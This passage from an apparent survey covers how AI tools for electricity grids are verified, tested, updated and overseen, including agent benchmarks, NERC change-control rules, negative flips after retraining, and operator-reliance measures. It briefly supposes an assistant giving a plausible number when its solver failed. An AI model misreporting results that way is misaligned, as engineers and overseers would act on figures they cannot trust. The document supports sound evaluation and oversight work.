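The INESC TEC framework does not test drift, since its random disturbances last only half an hour on average. A simulator could test it by slightly raising solar output or shifting a meter's readings each week and recording how much damage occurs before the alarm. Researchers have studied drift in grid models much less than sudden disturbances, although it will probably affect every forecaster eventually.

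### What a worst-case guarantee says

All of these tests can miss an input that causes disaster, but developers can search for such inputs deliberately. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (Parker, 2026) used optimisation to find where a model of a 14-bus grid made its largest errors. Some voltage predictions were wrong by 8% of the normal voltage, and changing the voltage at one bus by 4% was enough to turn a training example into an input on which the model failed badly.

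A search shows that the worst error is at least as large as the one it found. Formal verification works from the other side and proves that no error exceeds a certain size. For a model f, a set X of permitted inputs and a safety limit, it looks for the largest violation:

worst violation = max over all x in X of the amount by which f(x) exceeds the limit

An exact calculation quickly becomes too slow because each neuron in a typical network can be active or inactive, and the number of combinations multiplies with each neuron. Verification software therefore calculates simpler upper and lower limits on the model's output. If even the upper limit is safe, the model is safe too. If not, the software can divide the inputs into smaller regions and try again, but it may run out of time before finding an answer.

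*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applied this to models that find the cheapest safe way to run a grid. The networks had three hidden layers of at most 250 neurons each. The guarantees cover every combination of demand in which each customer load is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. For the models that predict all voltages directly, the table shows how far bus voltages could go outside their limits, as a share of normal voltage.

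| Buses | Worst case in 5,000 tests, special training | Proven bound, ordinary training | Proven bound, special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0% | 344% | 13% |
| 118 | 2% | 132% | 38% |
| 300 | 8% | 273% | 37% |
| 793 | 5% | 5,300% | 35% |

The special training, which penalised large worst-case bounds, clearly helped, but a bound of 35% is still far too high for a grid that normally keeps voltages within about 10% of normal. The model may never be that wrong, since the true worst case for the 793-bus grid lies somewhere between the 5% seen in tests and the proven 35%. Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all operational constraints, meaning they calculated a bound for each one, but the 57-bus grid is the only one for which they proved that line limits always hold.

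The guarantee also has limits that a buyer could easily overlook. It covers changes in demand on a fixed network, so it no longer applies when a line goes out of service or demand falls below 60%. It also assumes correct inputs, so a response that is safe for the reported demand can be unsafe for the actual demand.

Some guarantees cover outages but are weaker. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (Rahman, Qin and Kekatos, 2026) estimates the effects of losing a line by running a network repeatedly until its answer settles. On a 118-bus grid, the paper certifies that the answer will settle for all but three of 177 line outages, and in tests it settled for those three as well. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. The method was also only slightly faster than the fastest accurate conventional method, taking 3.9 seconds for 17,700 cases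 on a graphics processor against 4.7 seconds on an ordinary processor, so a control room might reasonably prefer the conventional one.

The approach is harder to apply to larger grids. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) relies on proofs for small systems and tests for medium-sized ones, and argues that the tests make validity "almost assured" for medium-sized systems. Relying on tests may be sensible engineering, but they don't prove validity.

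*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still calls neural network verification an open problem. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for a wrong one and gives none for "unknown". Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the answer is at least 94% likely to be correct. A benchmark for grid models could use similar scoring to discourage unfounded claims that a grid is safe.

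### When a language model calls grid software

Nobody can yet prove comparable limits for a large language model. Many developers instead have the model call conventional grid software, which uses a solver for the physics calculations. This removes errors from the model's own calculations but adds several other sources of error.

Suppose an engineer asks an AI assistant whether a line can go out of service tomorrow. The assistant may choose the wrong line or load today's grid instead of tomorrow's. It may pass a value in megawatts to a tool that expects kilowatts. If the solver fails to find a solution, the assistant may still give a plausible number. Even if each of ten steps succeeds 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 82% of the time.

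*Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) lists inconsistent grid layouts, missing data and wrong units among the causes of failure, and recommends keeping the solver's logs and failed runs for human review. *PFAgent* (2026) treats reliably translating a written request into a simulation as an unsolved problem. A wrong translation can be worse than a crash, because the solver will return a correct result for a simulation the user didn't request.

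Some safeguards work well. In *Grid-Orch* (2026), each calculation is a separate tool call with defined input and output types, so an engineer can trace every number to its source. Failed calls return hints such as "load the circuit first". The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) reports that two assistants kept the solver's result in every case tested, while the outright failures occurred when language models worked without a solver. A separate program recalculated the results, so the check did not rely on the assistant's description of them. Grid companies can simply measure the share of numbers in the final answer that match the solver's output.

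Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, test a whole task. The assistant has to find the most dangerous pairs of line outages on a 39-bus grid. There are 1,035 possible pairs, but it may check only 80 with the solver and report 20. The main score is the share of the 20 worst pairs that it both checked and reported. The benchmark also defines a false-safe rate:

false-safe rate = dangerous cases not both checked and reported / all dangerous cases

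The false-safe rate is a good idea, but even a perfect assistant would score 62%, because the test counts 52 pairs as dangerous and allows only 20 in the report. A buyer would have to compare an assistant's score with that minimum instead of zero.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found, checked and reported 30% of the worst pairs on average. A simple rule that picked pairs of heavily loaded lines scored 52%. Scoring only the final answer would not explain the other models' failures. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but usually did not submit its report, which reduced its score to 2%. Mistral-Nemo used only about a third of its permitted checks and repeated some of them. None of the language models tried to relieve the overloads, although they had a tool for it.

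The ranking will soon be out of date, and the test used simplified physics that ignores voltage. But Mylonas and colleagues also propose repeating tasks with different grid conditions and differently worded requests, which will remain useful for newer models. GPT-5.5 averaged six pairs out of 20 across eight versions of the same grid, with a standard deviation of about four, so a company that tested it only once could easily have seen a score of two or ten.

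## How can anyone know that an updated model is still fit for use?

Test results describe one version of a model, and vendors and grid companies replace versions often. Suppose a vendor sends a new version of a switching adviser and says it is more accurate. Before installing it, the grid company needs to know whether the file really came from the vendor, whether an authorized person approved the change, and whether the new version behaves acceptably on this grid. Update integrity covers all three, and each needs its own evidence, because a genuine, properly approved update can still give worse advice than the version it replaces.

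### Checking the file and what went into it

The simplest check on a file is a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash from a file of any size. Changing one of a model's millions of numbers produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The company calculates the hash of the file it received and compares it with the one the vendor published. If an attacker replaced both the file and the published hash, the hashes will still match.

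A digital signature makes that trick much harder. The vendor signs the hash with a secret key, and the company checks the signature with the matching public key. Public-key infrastructure, a system of certificates, links the public key to the vendor's name. *Software Integrity* (Ferris, 2024), a presentation from the organisation that monitors compliance with grid standards in Texas, lists hashes, signatures and public-key infrastructure as ways to verify software.

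A valid signature shows only that someone with the vendor's key signed the file. In 2020, attackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and added malicious code to an update before the company signed it, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. A signature is also not evidence of quality, since a vendor can sign a forecasting model that it accidentally trained on the wrong data.

The company also has to decide which files to check. A switching adviser depends on its settings, the code that prepares its inputs and often a physics solver. If someone changes a line's limit in the settings from 900 to 1,000 megawatts, the adviser's recommendations may change even though the model's hash stays the same.

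A company also can't learn anything about the training data from a hash. For that, it needs data provenance, a record of where the data came from, who handled it and what changes they made. With a good record, a company that discovers a faulty meter can find every model version that was trained on the meter's readings. But the record can be accurate even when the data is wrong, as it could have been if a training set had included the bad inputs that sometimes went unnoticed at ERCOT for more than six months.

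A software bill of materials lists a product's components. An AI bill of materials can add the model the developers started from and the data sets they used. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the systems that control physical equipment. It advises companies to ask vendors for a bill of materials and for details of the models in their products, such as where the vendor hosts them. But the minimum contents of a bill of materials are the same for AI as for any other software, so a vendor could meet the minimum without naming any training data sets.

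Bills of materials are most useful when a component turns out to be dangerous. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article from a consultancy, mentions that RubyGems, a public software library, removed more than 500 malicious packages after a spam campaign in May 2026. A grid company with complete lists could search them for those packages in minutes. The vendor usually compiles the list, though, so omissions are hard to spot, and a list of sound components doesn't show that the finished model works.

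### How the change rules apply to retraining

An approval record should name the exact version, the person who approved it and the date. It shows that someone accepted responsibility, but not how carefully they checked the model. NERC's standard CIP-010 governs such approvals for important control systems in North America. A consultant writing on Energy Central notes that NERC drafted almost all of its cybersecurity standards before generative AI became important, and that they contain nothing for or against it. Grid companies therefore have to work out for themselves how the rules apply to retraining.

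The version now in force, CIP-010-4, requires a baseline, a list of the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Changes to anything on the list need authorisation. Retraining may replace only a file of learned numbers and leave the list unchanged. Ampyx Cyber points out that vendors can also update a model on their own servers without changing the customer's baseline.

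FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved a successor that drops the fixed list, mainly because virtual machines (computers that exist only as software) change too often for it. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 2028 as the expected effective date for the new standards, though companies could adopt them from late November 2026. The table applies the main requirements of NERC's *CIP-010-5* to a retrained model.

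| Requirement | What it means for a retrained model |
|---|---|
| Authorise changes that alter cybersecurity controls | Applies only if the new version affects a control, such as network access or logins |
| Test those changes before live use, on high-impact systems | The test must cover the security controls, not the model's advice |
| Verify the source and integrity of new software | Applies if the supplier offers a way to do it, and may not cover a file of learned numbers |
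| Look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days, on high-impact systems | Covers changes to security controls |

A switching adviser that had started to recommend switching that causes overloads could pass all four. The 35-day interval is also long for a model that runs every five minutes, because the model would produce 10,080 recommendations between checks.

The new standard makes frequent retraining easier to manage. NERC accepts records that authorise a system to make changes automatically, so a company could probably approve a nightly retraining process once instead of approving 365 models a year. That approval would cover the process, so a new model could go into use without anyone having reviewed it.

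Another standard, CIP-013, requires companies to plan how they will verify vendors' software and learn about security weaknesses. In September 2025, FERC ordered NERC to strengthen the supply-chain rules within 18 months of the order taking effect. A forecasting model that has become unreliable on hot days has no security weakness in this sense, so its vendor might have nothing to report. CISA and its partners go further, asking vendors to disclose any sign that an AI product can give improper advice, but their guidance is voluntary.

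Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* lists changes that should reopen an approval, including a new model version, wider permissions, a new data connection and a change to the points where a person must approve an action. For a new model version, the company would keep the version's identifier and date, the release notes, the validation results and the decision about rolling back. Grid companies could adopt this list now, but they would still have to decide which validation results are good enough.

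### Counting the new mistakes

The standard way to check a new version's behaviour is a regression test, which reruns stored cases and compares the results with the old version's. A grid company's collection might include ordinary days, past near misses and simulated outages, each with a rule for what counts as a correct answer. CISA and its partners recommend testing first on separate test equipment, then on more realistic systems, before live use.

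Suppose a company runs both versions of its switching adviser on 1,000 stored cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version is better on average, with 80 failures instead of 100. But 30 of those 80 are cases that the old version got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these negative flips and measures their share of all cases:

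negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong / all cases = 30 / 1,000 = 3%

Average accuracy doesn't show the flip rate. The vendor could advertise the same improvement, from 90% to 92% correct, with a flip rate of zero if the new version failed only on cases the old one also failed, or 8% if all 80 failures were new.

Negative flips matter because people adapt to a model. Engineers may know that the old version handles a certain substation badly and check the model's advice there, but they have no reason to check the 30 cases that used to work. *ELODI* (2022) reports that negative flips typically include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence, so a company could not catch them all by reviewing only the model's uncertain answers.

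A model retrained on more data can still fail on cases the old model got right. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that the usual approach, training a new model on the old and new data together, leads to a high rate of these failures, called negative flips. Its remedy is to blend the weights of the old and new models, which are the numbers they learned in training. *ELODI* instead trains a single model to reproduce some of the stability of a group of models. This research comes from tasks such as classifying images and text, so the size of the effect on grid models is unknown.

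An update can also make a model more fragile without changing its answers on clean data. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes robustness negative flips, which are manipulated inputs that the old version handled correctly but the new one does not. A grid company could check for these flips by rerunning its stored cases with failed meters and altered readings.

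The flip rate needs a clear definition of a correct answer. For a switching adviser, a case could count as correct if a physical simulation shows that the recommended action overloads no line and meets the N-1 rule. For a demand forecaster, the company would have to choose a tolerance, such as 300 megawatts. An error that grew from 299 to 301 megawatts would then count as a flip, although nothing important had changed. The company could avoid this by instead counting the hours in which the error grew by more than 100 megawatts.

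Language-model assistants are also harder to compare because they can answer the same question differently each time. If every answer independently has a 95% chance of being right, two runs of the *same* version will have an average flip rate of 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%, so the 3% in the example would not be evidence of a harmful update. A company should first run the old version twice and use the flip rate between those runs as the baseline for judging the update.

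A low flip rate should not be a goal in itself. A vendor could reach zero by never changing the model, and a rule against all negative flips would have blocked an update that fixed 50 cases and broke 30. The rate is more useful as a reason to look at the 30 broken cases before deciding. The company should probably install the update if they are all slightly inefficient switching actions, but it should not if five of them could cause a blackout.

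### Four measures to try

Grid companies could record the following four measures using data they already have or could easily collect. All four are proposals that no published study appears to have tested on grid models.

**Flip rate weighted by consequence.** Each stored case gets a weight for the harm a wrong answer could do:

weighted flip rate = total weight of the negative flips / total weight of all cases

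Suppose 980 of the 1,000 cases are routine, with a weight of 1, and 20 are critical, with a weight of 100. If all 30 flips are routine, the weighted rate is 30 / 2,980, or 1%. If six are critical, the weighted rate is 624 / 2,980, or 21%. The unweighted flip rate is 3% both times. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the company should also report the number of critical flips. Even zero critical flips would be weak evidence that the new version handles critical cases reliably, because a version that fails 14% of such cases still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 in a row.

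The **share of traceable updates** is the percentage of updates for which the company can name the training data, the exact version and the person or approved process that authorised the update. If 47 of 50 updates have complete records, the share is 94%. The total of 50 may be too low, though, because it leaves out any update that nobody noticed. Comparing the hashes of the live files every day would catch such updates on the company's own computers.

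**Time to detect a bad update.** This depends on how bad the update is. Suppose a forecaster's daily error normally varies by about 250 megawatts around zero, and an update makes it 100 megawatts too high on average. If an alarm sounds when the average error since the update is three times what chance would typically produce, the wait is roughly:

days to detect ≈ (3 × daily variation / change in the average)² = (3 × 250 / 100)² ≈ 56

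An update that added 500 megawatts would take about three days to detect. A company should state the detection time for a fault of a given size. It could also shorten the wait by running the old version alongside the new one in shadow operation. Both versions receive the same weather forecast and make many of the same errors, so the difference between them might vary by only 50 megawatts from day to day. A 100-megawatt change would then stand out after about three days instead of 56. Staff would know to investigate, although the comparison would not show which version is wrong.

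**The time to restore the old version** should run from when someone raises the alarm until the old version is running and has been checked. Restoring the old file alone may not be enough, because the new version may have come with different settings or a different data format. CISA and its partners advise companies to maintain a known good state and to know when to restore from a backup, but they set no time limit. A company could measure this time in a drill by loading a deliberately flawed version on a test system and asking the staff on shift to replace it.

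The two times together show how much damage a bad update could do. If a switching adviser runs every five minutes, and the company needs three days to detect a problem and four hours to restore the old version, the new version will make 912 recommendations before it is replaced. With a flip rate of 3%, about 27 of them would be mistakes that the old version would not have made.

### When the vendor controls the model

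The company needs the model's files to do many of these checks. If a language-model assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the company sees only its answers, and the vendor can replace the model without changing the product's name. The company can't calculate a hash, delay the update or restore the old version unless the vendor lets it.

This is still uncommon in the most sensitive systems. Another consultant's post on Energy Central, from November 2025, reports that companies with high- and medium-impact systems hardly use the cloud for grid control, even if they want to. New rules may soon make it easier. WECC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-party Cloud Services* describes how NERC's drafting team tried to fit cloud services into the existing standards, gave up in August 2025 because too much would have had to change, and turned to a separate series of standards instead. Morgan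 Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes the proposed series as a parallel and more flexible framework.

Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) warns that grid companies must still demonstrate compliance when someone else does the work, and that auditors may want a vendor's documents overnight. A company therefore needs a contract that gives it the right to those documents. CISA and its partners also suggest asking whether the product can run on the company's premises, and letting the operator control when AI features are on.

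The contract should at least require the vendor to give notice of an update and let the utility run its stored cases on the new version before the switch. It should also require the vendor to keep the old version available for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. Vendors may resist because keeping old versions running for each customer costs money. A large utility can probably insist on these terms, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's schedule.

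A company can also check for unannounced changes by sending the assistant the same 200 questions every day. The questions could be based on an invented network so that they reveal nothing confidential. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right, the daily score will typically vary by about 1.5 percentage points. By the formula above, the company would detect a fall to 90% in about a day and a fall to 94% in about three weeks. The test would not show what the vendor had changed, and it would miss changes that affect only topics the questions don't cover.

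### When freezing a version makes it worse

A model that is tested thoroughly and then left alone can still become less accurate. The forecaster in the earlier drift example, whose overestimate grew by 15 megawatts a month, would be 90 megawatts too high after six months without retraining. Retraining it every night might remove most of that error, but no engineer can study a new model every morning. CISA and its partners recommend both continuously updating models with new data and validating them in simulation before deployment, but they don't explain how to balance the two.

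An automatic gate is one way to check updates. Each night, software trains a candidate model and tests it on the stored cases and the last few weeks of real data. The candidate goes live only if it is at least as accurate as the current version on the recent data and has no new failures on critical cases. Otherwise, the current version stays in use for another day, which usually lowers accuracy only slightly. If the gate rejects every candidate for a week, an engineer should find out why.

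Small changes can add up. Suppose each night's version has a flip rate of 0.1% compared with the previous night's, too low for any reasonable gate to reject. If the flips are all in different cases, the flip rate compared with the original version will reach 9% after 90 nights. The gate therefore also needs to compare each candidate with a fixed reference version that engineers have examined thoroughly. Some of the stored cases should stay hidden from the developers, who might otherwise keep adjusting the model until it passes the ones they know.

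Nightly retraining also makes it harder to decide which version to restore. If a meter failed unnoticed three weeks ago, the 21 models since then were all trained on its faulty readings, so restoring yesterday's version would not help. The company could use the provenance record to find the last version trained before the failure, but that version would be three weeks out of date. It might be better to remove the faulty readings and train a new model, provided the company can manage without one until the new version has passed its tests.

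## Can control-room operators tell when to rely on a model, and overrule it in time?

Even a model that passes every test before an update will sometimes give bad advice. For most tools that recommend actions, the last safeguard is the control-room operator, who can reject the advice. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the right to overrule a model does little good if the operator can't tell that the advice is wrong or notices too late. A grid company has to measure what its operators do in order to find out whether they are in control.

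### Why the override rate says little

The override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject, is the easiest figure to collect. A low rate may mean that the advice is good or that nobody checks it, while a high rate may mean that the advice is poor or that operators distrust a good model.

Suppose a switching adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Three operators handle the same 100 cases:

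| Operator | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 10% |
| B | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| C | 0 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

A and B have the same override rate, but A catches every error, while B could have done as well by rejecting every tenth recommendation unread. C also catches every error but makes the adviser useless. A company therefore needs two figures:

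correct acceptance = right recommendations accepted / all right recommendations
correct rejection = wrong recommendations rejected / all wrong recommendations

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise argues that tests of people who work with AI must measure together how well they catch its errors and how well they leave its correct output alone. Many experiments report figures that show neither. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they changed their minds after seeing its answer. Neither figure shows whether they were right to do so.

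Correct acceptance can also flatter an operator who pays no attention to the advice. If the operator would have chosen the recommended action anyway in 80 of the 90 cases, accepting it there reveals nothing about reliance. Researchers can separate these cases by asking for the operator's own choice before showing the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that use this first choice:

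relative AI reliance = wrong first choices corrected after right advice / all wrong first choices followed by right advice
relative self-reliance = right first choices kept despite wrong advice / all right first choices followed by wrong advice

Suppose the operator's first choice was wrong in the other 10 cases with right advice, and the operator switched to the right action in seven of them. Relative AI reliance is then 70%. If the operator's first choice was right in six of the 10 cases with wrong advice, and the operator stuck to it in three, relative self-reliance is 50%. Neither measure includes the remaining four cases, in which the operator's first choice and the advice were both wrong. Those may be the most dangerous cases, so a grid company should count them separately.

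All these measures require advice to be clearly right or wrong. If a switching action is safe but costs €20,000 more than necessary, accepting it is hardly a failure of oversight. Companies could apply the measures only to unsafe advice and record the extra cost of safe advice.

### Time, workload and alarms

An operator who spots a bad recommendation still has to find something better and carry it out:

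time to take over = time to notice + time to understand + time to find another action + time to carry it out

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) gave their test participant an operations manual with deadlines for correcting problems. If the loss of a component would push a voltage below 92% of normal, the operator has 15 minutes to correct the problem. Suppose it takes three minutes to notice that the model's advice won't work, four to understand why, seven to find another action and three to arrange it by telephone. That takes 17 minutes, two more than the manual allows.

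Finding another action can take much longer than seven minutes. According to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), staff in Germany typically need about 45 minutes to work out switching actions by hand at one stage of planning, and operators in Belgium try to do it in under 30. Close to real time, operators may have far less time. In a worked example in *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020), the operator has only a couple of minutes to decide on the one preventive action available.

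The assistant in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) produces a ranked list of actions in less than a second and leaves the final decision to the operator "to preserve human control". But if the operator needs 30 minutes to work out an alternative and the line will overload in five, they can realistically only choose from the list, do nothing or disconnect customers. A company should therefore compare the time operators need to take over with the time available, and report how often they had enough.

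*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) states that GridOptions, the tool at TenneT, reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance by giving operators a list of options instead of a single recommendation. That is plausible, but the options can share a flaw. If they all depend on the same wrong wind forecast, choosing carefully among them won't help. Before TenneT introduced the tool, its operators chose which actions to consider as well as which to take.

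Workload affects how quickly a person can take over. In the usual questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. A low workload can also be a problem, because an operator who has had nothing to do for hours may have lost track of the state of the grid.

Alarms are supposed to solve this by calling the operator back when the model can't cope. They need two measures as well:

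alarm relevance = alarms followed by a real need to act / all alarms
warned failures = failures preceded by a timely alarm / all failures

A model that sounded an alarm every five minutes would warn of every failure, but hardly any of its alarms would be relevant.

### The 2021 competition on trust

One competition in the Learning to Run a Power Network series tested alarms directly. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest, which ran in summer and autumn 2021. Its 100 participants submitted agents, which are programs that operate a simulated grid by themselves. Besides keeping the grid running, each agent had to warn an imaginary operator when it was about to fail.

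The grid was about a third of a standard 118-bus test network, divided into three alarm areas. Agents could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and could also change the output of power stations. About once a day, an automated opponent disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours. The final test consisted of 24 week-long scenarios, each of which ended early if any customers lost power.

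The organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget of at most three points. Each alarm used one point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day. An agent that exhausted the budget therefore had to wait 16 hours to send another alarm.

An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid failed. The organisers considered 35 minutes ideal because it would give an operator time to study the problem without raising the alarm too early. The published formula for a failure with a valid alarm is:

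alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| / 25) × area factor

The area factor is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. An agent that kept the grid running all week got 100 points, and one that failed without a valid alarm got −200. Under this formula, a warning 20 minutes ahead for the right area would earn 40 points. The reported scores instead fit a version with the fraction squared, which would give 64.

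The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the score for operating cost 70%. The top five were:

| Entry | Total | Operating cost | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures and the runner-up in four of eight. Most of the failures without warning came right after the opponent disconnected a high-voltage line, which left no time for an alarm.

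The winning agent used a neural network to search for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, checked the best ones in the simulator, and raised an alarm only if none worked. The runner-up relied more on simple rules, such as whether a line was overloaded, and on a learned estimate of whether an alarm was appropriate. It reacted faster and used up its alarm budget more often. It had too few points for an alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

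This decided the outcome of one January scenario. The runner-up sent the last alarm it had points for 75 minutes before the grid failed, which was too early to count, and lost 200 points. The winner got through the same difficult evening and failed only near the end of the week, with 20 minutes' warning and points left. Luck also played a part. In two other scenarios, both agents' last alarms came at about the right time partly because they had no points left for later ones.

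The agents were poor at locating the trouble. The published scores imply that only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area, fewer than expected from random guessing among three areas. Marot and colleagues conclude that the agents could not yet be considered trustworthy enough.

### What the alarm score missed

The score rewarded good warnings. An agent that survived 16 scenarios and failed eight would have had an alarm score of 0 if it never gave a valid alarm, and 100 if it gave perfect warnings before all eight failures.

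But needless alarms barely lowered the score. An agent that survived the week got 100 points however many alarms it had sent, so the attention budget was the only limit on them. Marot and colleagues report that the winner sent about 0.63 alarms a day and the runner-up 0.78. Over all 24 scenarios, that comes to roughly 80 alarms for the winner, which gave a valid warning of five failures, and 105 for the runner-up, which gave a valid warning of four. Some of the other alarms may have pointed to real dangers that the agent then dealt with, but an operator would still have had to look into each one.

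A separate experiment by Marot and colleagues also showed a deeper problem with comparing agents by their warnings. They combined the same alarm rules with two agents, one that never acted and one that searched for remedial actions in the simulator. Neither agent completed any of the 24 scenarios, each a month long, so there were 24 failures to warn about for each agent.

| Alarm rule | Passive agent: valid alarms | Active agent: valid alarms |
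|---|---|---|
| Warn if a line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Also warn if losing one more line would cause a serious overload | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The passive agent gave more valid warnings because its failures were easier to foresee. If a line is out, another is overloaded and nobody intervenes, the grid will probably fail. The active agent solved many of these simple problems, so its remaining failures had more complicated causes. It also used up its attention budget on alarms about overloads that its own actions then relieved. A company that compared agents by the share of failures they warned about could therefore choose the least helpful one.

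No human took part in the competition, and its imaginary operator never responded to alarms, so warnings did nothing to prevent failures. It therefore could not show whether 35 minutes is enough for a person to take over, or whether knowing the area helps. A more direct test would stop the simulation at the alarm, hand the grid to a real operator and count how many failures that person prevents. In that test, the passive agent's warnings would be useful only if they came while the operator could still save the grid.

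The next competition, in 2022, used a larger grid with much more renewable power and dropped the alarms. The 2023 competition, held with the Paris region, brought warnings back, but agents now had to name the particular lines whose loss they could not handle. They lost points if they failed without raising an alert, or if they raised an alert about a line and then coped with losing it. This scoring discourages needless warnings much more directly than an attention budget does, but the competition still involved no real operator. Alarms are still part of the research. A presentation by AI4REALNET (2026), the EU project on grids, railways and air traffic, lists an alarm function among the parts of its assistant platform.

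### Studies with people

Few studies have tested a grid tool with the people who would use it. The most thorough method comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with a realistic copy of a control room. Wenskovitch and colleagues tested ACAT, a neural network that recommends how to prevent overloads and voltage problems. They recorded completion times, the size of the changes made to the grid and any limits still violated at the end. A chest strap measured heart-rate variability, which tends to fall as mental effort rises, and questionnaires covered workload and trust.

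The method is better than the evidence it has produced so far, because the pilot had only one participant. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes him as a power-system research engineer with control-room experience. He worked through seven scenarios, each with and without the tool. He was slower with it in four and faster in three, but he solved one of those three immediately from memory. The overall difference in time was not statistically significant.

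He also distrusted the tool. In five of the seven scenarios, his average ratings for it were 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. ACAT often recommended cutting customers off, although he solved every scenario without doing so, and it identified equipment by numbers instead of the substation names that operators know. So his scepticism looks more like sound judgement than under-reliance. But the study did not sort the recommendations into right and wrong ones, so it doesn't show how often he correctly accepted or rejected them.

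In one scenario the tool may have helped him despite his low opinion of it. His score for disruption to the grid fell from 369 without the tool to 182 with it, but he took about 15 minutes instead of eight. His score also fell, to 285, when he repeated the scenario without the tool, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test of the congestion tool GridOptions, with all eight senior operators who used it at TenneT, where several of the researchers work. Each operator did 11 small tasks, such as finding the overloaded hours, and answered questions about trust. Three then worked more freely with the tool and rated its usability and their workload.

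| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |

These are excellent results for a user interface. Four operators completed every task without help, and no operator failed a task. But the tasks tested whether operators could navigate the tool, not whether they could judge its advice. The workload score comes from calm test sessions with three people, two of whom the researchers had picked because they did well in the first round. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no situations where the tool's advice was less than ideal, and that stress might change the results.

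*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), a later study at TenneT, examines how operators' needs change as an overload approaches. In two sessions, operators thought aloud while they worked. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time but uncertain forecasts, while in real time the problem is clear but they have to act quickly. The paper proposes a different way of working with the software for each situation, including a search limited to five minutes for emergencies. It is a design study and did not measure whether operators made better decisions. AI4REALNET has also written protocols for testing workload, trust and user experience, but the CORDIS report on the project up to September 2025 gives no results from such tests.

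None of these studies deliberately gave operators wrong advice and counted how often they caught it. A simulator trial could do this, but it would need many cases. An operator who catches all ten planted errors might still miss as many as one in four in the long run.

Planting more errors also makes the test less realistic. If one recommendation in five is wrong, operators will quickly become suspicious and check everything, which they may not do with a model in real use that is wrong once in a hundred times. At that lower rate, a test would need 1,000 recommendations to include ten errors. Companies could spread these recommendations over many months of ordinary simulator training, without telling operators which sessions contain errors.

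### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Operators can become less watchful because a model is usually right. Suppose a model is wrong once in 200 recommendations and a proper check takes five minutes. An operator who checks every recommendation will spend more than 16 hours, on average, for each error found. Skipping the check will seem reasonable on almost every shift, but an operator who gets used to skipping it may miss the error when it comes.

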